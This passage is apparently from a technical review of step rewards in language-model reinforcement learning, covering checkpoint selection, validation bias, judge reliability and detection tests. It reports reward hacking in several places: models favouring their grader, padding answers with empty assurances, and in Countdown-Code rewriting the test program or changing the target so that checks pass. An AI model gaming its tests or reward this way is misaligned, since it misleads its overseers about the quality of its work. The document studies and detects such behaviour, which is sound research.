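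Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on three models whose aims they knew, having trained one to favour the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time, but on three other sets of tasks it showed the user-favouring model leaning slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model, not to the measurement. In a further check, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to hack rewards sided with the grader by 86 percentage points on one coding habit, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

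This is good evidence that a model can become more responsive to its grader during reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning generally has this effect, since the trend comes from a single run. It also provides little evidence about step rewards in particular, because nobody compared runs with and without them. Step rewards might encourage the same tendency by giving the model more of the grader's preferences to learn, or they might build habits that do not depend on the grader.

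Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader, but did not test a model whose step reward counts in training and not in validation. Leaving the step reward out of the validation score does not change what a model believes about the grader. If the training and validation prompts look the same, they don't indicate which rewards will count, so even a model that tailors its writing to the grader has no basis for writing differently. It might write differently if the validation prompts hinted at the change, for example by leaving out an instruction to number the steps.

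## How do choices based on the validation score shape the final model?

Validation shapes the final model even if the model has no information about what validation measures, because developers use the score to choose between models. They save twenty checkpoints and release one, stop a run when accuracy stops rising, or try several values of λ and several step rewards. Each choice discards the models with lower scores, so the released model tends to have whatever properties raise the score.

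*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for designing robot rewards, writes Singh, Lewis and Barto's idea of an optimal reward as

R* = argmax E[F(A(R))]

where A(R) is the policy that training produces under reward R, and F is the fitness by which the designer judges it. Here R is the shaped reward and F is validation accuracy.

### Equal accuracy, different reasoning

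Suppose two checkpoints each answer 300 of 500 validation problems correctly. The working behind those correct answers is sound in 270 cases for the first checkpoint and 180 for the second. Answer-only validation gives both 60%, so the team might keep the later one. If the second answers one more problem correctly, the team will prefer it.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether checking only the final decision can separate better explanations from worse ones. In the task, a model explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks an action, and a program computes exactly which features of the situation determined the decision. The team wrote explanations of varying quality and compared them in pairs. A scorer that checked only the decision scored the worse explanation higher 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better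 than chance.

These were single explanations, not checkpoints. Checkpoints that reason better often answer better too, so selecting on answers can indirectly favour good reasoning, but only while some answers are still wrong. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model on the decision alone, its decision score reached the maximum within a few updates. The faithfulness of its reasons went from 0.731 to 0.714, while two runs trained on the exact reasons averaged 0.871.

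Another scorer checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it could not detect unnecessary ones. It ranked the worse explanation higher only 20.8% of the time, much less often than the decision check, but it did more harm as a training reward. The model learned to cite extra features, and faithfulness fell to 0.667. This suggests that an imperfect step score may be more useful for choosing between models than for training them, provided the models haven't trained on it.

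### The best of twenty equal checkpoints

The selected checkpoint's validation score also tends to be too high. Suppose a team validates 20 checkpoints on 32 problems, and every checkpoint has a true accuracy of 50%. Each score then has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 32), or 8.8 points. If the errors are independent and approximately normal, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the team will select a checkpoint that scores about 66% but is no better than the others.

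The table gives the average excess, in percentage points, for other numbers of problems and checkpoints:

| Validation problems | Standard error | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.8 | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 1,319 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The excess is usually smaller in practice because checkpoints from one run answer the same problems. An easy set of problems raises all their scores together without favouring any of them. Only errors that differ between checkpoints inflate the maximum.

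If the checkpoints do differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true accuracies and σ that of the noise. If both follow normal distributions, the real share of the lead is on average

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ at 2 points and 32 validation problems, the highest-scoring of 20 checkpoints appears to be 17 points above average but is actually only 0.8 points above. With 500 problems, it appears to be 5.6 points above and is actually 2.5 points above. A larger validation set therefore leads to a better choice of checkpoint and a more accurate estimate of its performance.

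The team needs a separate test set to get an unbiased estimate. It chooses a checkpoint using the validation problems, then scores only that checkpoint on the test problems. Because the test problems played no part in the choice, luck is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. If the team tests all 20 checkpoints and picks again, the test set becomes a second validation set. Jayadas and colleagues had this problem because they chose checkpoints using the same questions on which they reported results.

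Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the bias in 75 runs that trained models to imitate example answers. They picked each run's best checkpoint using half of the test questions. It beat the run's final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half and by 0.05 points on the other half. In a related analysis, choosing the checkpoint by accuracy on about 300 separate validation examples beat keeping the final checkpoint by 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35.

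Checkpoint selection probably matters more in reinforcement learning, where a late checkpoint can be far worse than an early one. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) recomputed its results under several selection rules. Taking each run's best checkpoint, rather than the one reached after a fixed amount of training, added an average of 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the paper's own methods. That gain is partly real and partly luck. The paper also notes that most work in the area doesn't state which selection rule it used.

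It is easy to follow a sound rule for choosing checkpoints, which is to treat all methods alike and not use the test sets. *AIPO* (2026), on a method for training reasoning models, does this by holding out part of the training data and scoring every method on it every 10 updates. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), on agents that work in a command line, also chooses checkpoints without using its final benchmarks. It notes that a baseline that deteriorates late in training is then still judged at its earlier peak. A table of final scores can therefore hide an unstable reward, and the paper examines the full training curves separately.

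### Stopping before a collapse

Rentschler and Roberts (January 2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, give an example of a problem that such a table could hide. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K without using the answer key for the reward. Instead, an evaluator, which was the same model with its current parameters, received the problem, the whole solution and the extracted answer, and was asked whether the answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that it would reply yes. This reward judges the whole response rather than each step, but a model can raise either kind of reward without getting more answers right.

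Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and stayed close to that of a model trained on checked answers. When the researchers trained for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the answer many times and offering empty assurances that it had to be correct. Group standardisation can't explain the collapse, because the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Averaging the judgements of four evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

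A team that stopped when validation accuracy peaked would release a model from before the collapse. But Rentschler and Roberts point out that early stopping doesn't fix the underlying weakness. The evaluator would still reward empty assurances, so a longer run with the same reward could fail in the same way. The chosen checkpoint might already have begun to give such assurances, since accuracy falls only once the habit causes wrong answers.

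Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have been much worse here, because the reward was still rising during the collapse. Yet in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, keeping the checkpoint that scored highest on its own training reward was one of the four design choices, out of 30, that clearly helped. This rule can work while the training reward and performance on the real goal rise together, and a team needs the validation score to check whether they do.

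Changing the reward worked better than adding evaluators. For a fraction of the training prompts, Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answer before asking for its judgement. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when that fraction was 10%, and fell only slightly when it was 1%. They tested this on one model and one dataset of fairly easy problems, so other models or datasets could require a larger fraction.

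Another experiment made an answer score sensitive to reasoning by changing the test problems. The model received the true answer with each question during training, but a random answer from the dataset at test time. Models trained for correctness, whether judged by the answer key or by the evaluator, relied heavily on the supplied answer and argued for it. A model trained on whether its solution followed logically from the question was right more than 80% of the time. If the validation problems had also come with true answers, a model could have gotten a perfect score by copying them.

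### Tuning λ and searching for rewards

Choosing λ by validation accuracy gives some protection against harmful step rewards, since a value that causes a collapse will score lower than one that doesn't. But it also disfavors rewards with benefits that accuracy doesn't measure, such as DeepSeek-AI's language-consistency reward.

Each additional value of λ a team tries gives it another chance at a lucky validation score. Suppose it tries four values with 20 checkpoints each and compares the best of these 80 checkpoints with the best of 20 from a single outcome-only run. With 500 validation problems, the step reward would have an expected advantage of more than a point even if all 100 checkpoints were equally good. For a fair comparison, the outcome-only control needs as many attempts.

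Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (May 2026) automated the whole search in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. They had the language model Kimi K2 write ten reward functions in each of five rounds. They used each one, on top of three fixed rewards for format and correctness, to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 500 GRPO updates. Then they ranked the reward functions by the trained models' F1 scores on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, and gave Kimi K2 the ranking before the next round.

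By their definitions, their F1 score equals 2a/(1 + a), where a is the share of all questions with a correct, readable answer. F1 therefore always ranks models in the same order as plain accuracy, so the search selected for answer accuracy rather than the supposed balance between correct answers and correct format.

The best single reward counts lines. It pays 3 points for at least three non-empty lines of reasoning, 2 for two and 1 for one, whatever they contain. The researchers also trained on combinations of the discovered rewards. "Strict" accuracy requires the answer to be inside the right tags, while "flexible" accuracy also accepts a number found elsewhere in the output:

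| Rewards added to the fixed three | Strict accuracy | Flexible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | – |
| Line count | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| Top three | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| Top five | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| Best combination (one from each round) | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Five at random | 2.4% | – |

The search selected partly for well-formed tags. The top-three combination scores 7.5 points lower than the best one on the strict measure but the same on the flexible measure. There is no flexible score for the fixed rewards alone, so it is unclear how much of the 22-point improvement comes from better arithmetic.

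Ahmadi and colleagues used the same questions to rank the rewards and to report the results, with no separate final test. This can't account for the improvement, because with a standard error of about 1.3 points, the best of 50 equally good rewards would score only about 3 points too high by chance. But it does make the order of the top rewards unreliable. When they retrained the best combination with two other seeds, it scored 65.2% and 62.7%, so the reported 66.0% was the highest of three runs.

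The paper credits the gain to the ranked feedback given to Kimi K2, because five randomly chosen rewards failed. But the five were drawn only once, and one of them had already reduced accuracy to 3.0% on its own. That reward gave a large bonus for right answers with at most 30 words of reasoning, and the model learned to write almost nothing and guess. The comparison shows that screening out bad rewards helps, but not that the feedback helped Kimi K2 write better ones. The average F1 score did rise from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the fifth, with a dip in between.

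Rewarding line count could also encourage padding, although the reward stops growing at three lines. The trained model averaged about six lines, and its correct solutions had more lines and more arithmetic than its wrong ones. Ahmadi and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model wasn't simply adding empty lines. They did not check whether the lines were correct, and the search did not favour rewards that led to correct lines.

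Robots show more visibly what a search can miss. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 policies for walking and crawling earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the only two people who rated the videos, both co-authors of the paper, judged all nine unnatural. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with a measured force of over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

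### Rewards that suit one learner

A fresh test set can show whether a team has overfitted its choice to the validation problems, but not whether a reward works only with the algorithm and settings used to find it. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this second kind of overfitting in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a version of the grid world with food and water that Singh, Lewis and Barto had used. A reward there consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The true score again counts the time steps without hunger.

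They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns a value for each action, and ranked the rewards by the true score. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated. Changing the discount factor gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. Agents trained on one reward averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 good steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8. Across four algorithms and 107 rewards, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

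The true score covers all of training, so it mixes how fast an agent learns with how good it becomes. A small grid world may also exaggerate the problem. But the same kind of dependence appeared in language models, where Wang's prediction reward ruined agents under GRPO but not under PPO.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to design a reward and choose an algorithm for the task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and chose one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had rejected another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a broad definition of overfitting, because the rejected reward had to do much better with only one of the three.

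The study also found that 53% of the participants made a more basic error. Each of their final rewards had an optimal policy that failed at the task in at least one layout. Most participants had rated how good each state was, without working out how much reward an agent could collect by staying there. One gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to drink forever.

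These results mean that a λ that works well for a step reward may stop working well when the group size, the learning rate or the base model changes. Ahmadi and colleagues tested their rewards on one model with one algorithm, so it is still unknown whether line counting would help another model.

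## How can a harmful effect be detected?

A step reward that helps one model may harm another, so a team has to test for harm again whenever it changes the model, the algorithm or λ. The tests that need the least compute use the training logs and saved solutions. Tests that involve training extra models need more compute, but only they can show that the step reward caused a change.

### Log each reward term

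The total reward hides which term is moving, so the team should log the outcome reward and the weighted step reward separately. Averages alone are not enough. Under GRPO a term affects the update only through its differences within a group, so the team also needs the variance of each term within groups. If S is the sum of a rollout's step rewards, the variance of the shaped reward in a group is

Var(R_out) + λ² Var(S) + 2λ Cov(R_out, S)

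In the pen problem at λ = 0.5, the three parts are 0.25, 0.31 and 0.25, so the step reward already varies more than the outcome reward. The covariance is positive because the right solutions have more good steps on average. If it turns negative, wrong solutions have higher step rewards on average than right ones.

If the step reward supplies most of the variance in most groups, it is the main influence on training whatever the value of λ, and the team should check the normalisation first. If the average step reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls, the model may be hacking the reward, and the team should examine the saved solutions more closely. If both rise, there is no cause for alarm in the logs, but the team cannot tell from them whether the working has deteriorated.

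Wang could not tell how much of the variation within groups came from the prediction reward, because the logs contained only batch averages. This variation also needs to be tracked over time. Wang's reward for confidence soon reached nearly the same value in every rollout, which left GRPO little variation to amplify, and that run did not collapse.

The same log should record the number of steps and tokens per solution and how many solutions hit the token limit, since Wang's early-warning rule relied on this kind of behaviour. A team can run the padding test before training starts.

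### Score the same solutions three ways

For the next test, the team takes solutions to the same held-out problems from the starting model and from a later checkpoint. It scores each solution for answer accuracy, for the training step reward, and for step quality by a measure that played no part in training. This adds a third rule to the comparison of two sets of problems under two scoring rules. The table shows what each pattern of changes suggests:

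| Training step reward | Accuracy | Independent step quality | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | Training is going well, though outcome rewards alone might have done as much |
| Up | Up | Down | The model gets more answers right with worse working, which answer-only validation misses |
| Up | Down | Up | Better steps are costing right answers, because λ is too high or longer solutions hit the token limit |
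| Up | Down | Down | Reward hacking |
| Flat | Up | Up | The outcome reward is probably responsible, and the step reward is too weak or already at its maximum |
| Flat | Up | Down | The outcome reward is encouraging shortcuts |
| Flat | Down | Up | Suspect the answer extraction, the token limit or the independent measure |
| Flat | Down | Down | General damage, such as from amplified noise, and not exploitation of the step score |

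Researchers have used similar comparisons on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family scored the same responses every 20 updates, and a growing gap between their scores counted as a sign of hacking.

Such a gap can arise because the training judge makes mistakes or because the rubric leaves out some faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two causes. It first uses a panel of three stronger judges to apply the training rubric to the same responses. If the training judge credits a criterion that the panel rejects, the training judge is probably wrong. Judges without the rubric then look for faults that it doesn't cover.

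Both problems occur in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty graders, reports that under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. Under a strong judge, that share did not grow, but judges without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A team with a process reward model therefore benefits from two independent judges, one that scores the same qualities more accurately and one that uses its own definition of good reasoning.

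The team should compare changes in these scores rather than their levels. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the scores from both rubric-free judges improved, but their levels were far apart.

### A process score that repeats the reward

A separate process score is no help if it measures what the model trained on. Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER*, published in November, trained small models to solve mathematics problems through labelled actions such as planning, calling a calculator, verifying and answering. Alongside accuracy they report a Process Score. For each solution it equals

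0.4 × format + 0.2 × verification + 0.2 × brevity + 0.2 × answer − 0.5 × premature answer

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The first term is the share of formatting checks that the solution passes, and each of the others is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The training reward contains exactly the same quantity, with a weight of 0.5 against 2 for a right answer, so the overlap is complete.

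The score also does not measure whether the reasoning is correct. A solution with a plan for the wrong calculation, a verification step and a wrong answer can score 1 if it is short and well formatted.

Dixit and colleagues did train an outcome-only control, using the 7-billion-parameter model Falcon-H1R-7B and testing on GSM8K:

| Training | Accuracy | Process Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 79.06% | 0.67 |
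| Outcome-only control | 82.35% | 0.69 |
| Full reward without the process term | 82.18% | 0.61 |
| Full reward | 85.96% | 0.79 |

The rise in Process Score from 0.69 to 0.79 shows that the model learned the behavior that was rewarded. The 3.6-point gain in accuracy is better evidence that the extra rewards helped, but the figures need checking. Each model answered each of the 1,319 test problems once, so 1,133 right answers would be 85.90% and 1,134 would be 85.97%. Neither matches the reported 85.96%.

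The paper also reports where solutions first go wrong. For all three models in that analysis, the share of solutions with no error equals accuracy, so the measure apparently treats every solution with a right answer as free of errors. It would miss solution D in the pen problem.

### A task with a known true reward

A team can test its detection methods on a task where it knows exactly which solutions are hacks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, first released in March 2026) builds such a task from the Countdown numbers game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test program, and can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the model's expression solves the original problem. Training uses the proxy reward and a format reward, while the true reward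 is used only for evaluation. A hack is a solution with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to hack. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, hacked 60.7% of the time with greedy decoding. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, it wrote an expression that equals 175 and changed the target to 175.

Hacking became more common when the models first imitated 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were hacks. After this preparation and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a hacking rate of 96.3% with greedy decoding and 85.0% with random sampling. It almost always rewrote the test program so that any answer passed. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero after the same preparation. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the o4-mini solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct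 hardly hacked, and its true reward reached about 0.78.

Countdown-Code has no step rewards, but it shows that validation can be badly misleading when it uses a score the model can manipulate. Judged by the proxy reward, the 7-billion-parameter model would have looked at least 96.3% accurate. About one bad example in 80 changed how reinforcement learning affected this model, so an outcome-only control has to start from exactly the same checkpoint as the run with step rewards.

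Khalifa and colleagues had no exact measure of hacking on ordinary programming problems, so they used a small language model to detect it. Its labels matched human labels in 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. Measuring step quality usually requires this kind of judge too.

### How far to trust an independent step measure

Judges are weakest at grading solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and answer-only validation misses these cases too. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning while keeping the answer. They removed a premise, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the argument with a circular one, then asked nine reasoning models to grade the results.

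All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but the share of damaged solutions they marked down ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution that justified its answer with an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and credited the solution with an equation it did not contain. Process reward models failed in similar ways.

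The right answer itself seems to sway the judges. In open-weight models, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one, which often reversed the verdict. On an easier set of problems, people did better than most of the models, marking down 74.5% of damaged solutions, but they were close to chance when a step was missing. Some of these errors may therefore reflect disagreement about how much a solution can leave out.

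Finding the wrong step is also hard. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, used four open models to compare ways of locating the first error. When the models read a whole solution at once, they found the first error in 46% to 81% of flawed school-level mathematics solutions, and in 12% to 45% of flawed medical reasoning. A mistake can seem plausible until a later step exposes it, so a judge may mark the later step as the first error. Counting solutions with any error is probably a safer way to track step quality over time than relying on the error's position.

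According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), PRMs also often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, partly because correct steps outnumber wrong ones in their training data. On *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of logical and scientific reasoning, PRMs and language models were likewise much less accurate on flawed solutions than on sound ones. A good benchmark result may not carry over to a team's own problems. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, concludes that many reward models generalise poorly to new subjects and formats.

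Judges' errors make real differences in the rate of hacking look smaller. The judges that Ren and colleagues used to detect shortcuts caught 61% of the hacked solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. If the true share of hacks rose by 10 points, the flagged share would rise by only 4.4 points (10 × (0.61 − 0.17)), and the team would need about five times as many solutions to detect the change than error-free judges would require.

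A judge that becomes easier to fool during training is a worse problem. Suppose 30% of solutions are hacks both before and after training, but the judge catches 61% of them before and only 40% after. The flagged share falls from 30% to 24%, which looks like an improvement. *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that its comparison can't rule out this kind of change in a stronger judge's errors. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a model trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool the stronger judge used for evaluation.

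### Errors that judges share

A judge from another developer helps less than it might seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Adding judges reduces errors that differ between them, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a panel cannot correct an error that all its members make.

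*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) traced such a shared error from the judges into the models they trained. For each factual question, a model earned 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for writing "I don't know". The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After 120 updates, the model refused to name 98% of the other former-state capitals it had known. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

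To separate the effect of the judges' pattern of errors from that of their strictness, Yue and Vance also trained models on the answer key plus random rejections, so that these models abstained as often as the judge-trained ones. The Llama models trained this way refused to answer 50% of the questions about former-state capitals, while models trained with four different judges refused 89% to 98%. But over all new questions, the two groups withheld about the same number of answers they had known, 26.6 and 25.5 per 100. Overall accuracy and abstention rates therefore did not reveal the loss.

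The four judges came from different developers, but when any one of them rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges still removed 85% of the category in one of the two models tested and 95% in the other. But models trained with a much stronger judge, or with one that could see the reference answer, refused none of these capitals.

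These judges scored final answers, so the result applies to step measures by analogy. It suggests giving the independent judge information that the training judge lacked, such as a reference solution, and reporting its scores by problem type. People should also label a sample of solutions from each model without knowing which model wrote them. The sample has to be recent, because labels made before training cannot show whether the judge's errors have changed.

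### Train an outcome-only control

If the scores still suggest harm, the team can train again without the step reward. This control run should have the same starting checkpoint, data, prompts, token limits, seeds, number of rollouts and number of updates. If accuracy falls equally in both runs, the cause is something they share, such as harder data or too high a learning rate. If accuracy falls only in the run with step rewards, the step reward is the likely cause. Because scoring the steps also takes compute, a team concerned about compute use should compare the runs at equal compute as well as at equal updates.

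*MLToolBench* (2026) is a good model for such a comparison. It trained a 35-billion-parameter agent with a new method, SPICE, and a control with outcome rewards alone. All runs started from the same checkpoint and used the same 80 tasks for 100 updates. It evaluated the final checkpoint of every run, which prevented selecting checkpoints that scored well by chance. Over three seeds, SPICE succeeded on 68.7% of familiar kinds of task and the control on 47.9%. On unfamiliar kinds, the gap was only 5 points (48.0% against 43.0%). SPICE also keeps a bank of solutions, so the comparison tests the whole method and not just its reward.

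### Shuffle the step scores

An outcome-only control cannot show why the step reward has an effect. The scores may steer the model towards certain steps, or they may only create differences within groups that GRPO amplifies. A placebo run separates these explanations by shuffling the step scores between the rollouts in each group. In the pen problem, solutions A to D earned 3, 2, 0 and 1 for their steps, and after a shuffle they might get 0, 3, 1 and 2. The average and spread stay the same, but the scores no longer depend on what each solution contains.

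| Step reward, compared with the control | Placebo, compared with the control | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Equally worse | Amplified variation does the harm, so change the normalisation or the weight |
| Worse | No worse | The model is exploiting the scores, or they favour bad steps, so change the step reward |
| Better | Equally better | The gain does not depend on what the scores measure |
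| Better | No better | The content of the step scores helps |

Both kinds of harm can occur together, as in Wang's experiments, where random scores did damage but the real prediction reward did far more.

Placebos can also correct a result that looks better than it is. Wang's test with shuffled predictions showed that the gain from the separate prediction loss did not depend on their content. Another run with the same amount of computation but no text to learn reached only 48.6%, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain either.

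Shuffling also breaks any link between step scores and right answers. In the pen problem, the right solutions earned an average of 2 for their steps and the wrong ones 1. A team can keep that link by running a second placebo that shuffles scores only among solutions with the same outcome. If this placebo works as well as the real step reward, the scores probably help only by repeating information already in the outcome reward.

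If a placebo improves accuracy, the experiment isn't necessarily flawed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) recounts reports of large gains for the Qwen-Math models on a standard mathematics test after training on coin-flip rewards. Other researchers suspect that these models had already seen the test problems. Problems written after the model's training data ended are therefore safer for this comparison.

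### How many problems does the test need?

Suppose the control is right 50% of the time and the step-reward model 55%. To detect this difference in 80% of experiments, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, an unpaired test needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

problems for each model. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the difference to detect would roughly quadruple the number of problems.

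This assumes that the two models solve different problems. If they solve the same ones, most problems are easy for both or hard for both, and these tell the team nothing about which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the problems that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If d is the share of such problems, the number needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.05²) / 0.05²

With d at 20%, the formula gives about 620 problems in total, and both models answer all of them. If the two models' answers were unrelated, d would be 50% and the formula would again give about 1,560. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes how the power of this test rises as the models agree more often. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), pairing cut the number of problems needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 real pairs of models.

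The video models that Ma and colleagues trained show the benefit of comparing models question by question. On 1,000 questions, the step-reward model scored 55.8% and the control 52.3%. Treating these scores as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the difference could easily be chance. But the step-reward model alone was right on 124 questions and the control alone on 89, and McNemar's test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.02.

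A team can also sample several answers to each problem, which reduces the noise from random decoding. The sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) accounts for this.

### Why one run of each is not enough

A test on more problems can only establish that two particular models differ. Another seed might reverse the result, so the team has to repeat the training too. If s is the standard deviation of scores between seeds and δ the difference to detect, each method needs about

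k = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

runs. With s at 5 points, Verma calculates that it takes 16 runs per method to detect a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. More test problems barely reduce these numbers. On 1,560 problems, the noise from the choice of problems is only about 1.3 points, far less than the 5 points between seeds.

The spread between seeds varies so much between experiments that each team has to measure its own. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), the standard deviation over three seeds was only about 0.3 points, partly because each score averages 14 benchmarks, so the new method's 3.15-point lead was clear after three pairs of runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds and got accuracies 7.7 points apart, a wider range than any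 change to the data or the recipe produced. Yet all three models wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek. A step measure may therefore need more or fewer seeds than accuracy does.

Giving both methods the same seeds is sensible but may not reduce the noise. In the visual reasoning experiment, the differences between paired runs had a standard deviation of 0.61 points, slightly more than expected from unrelated runs with the same spread. After a few updates, the two models write different solutions, and the shared seed no longer keeps their training similar.

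Many teams can't run enough seeds to detect small effects. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of random rewards, used 16 or 32 seeds for each of its five conditions, but experiments on step rewards more typically use three. A collapse is much easier to detect. Given the spread among Wang's three baseline runs, detecting a 5-point loss would take about 28 runs per method, while the fall to nearly zero was obvious from a single run.
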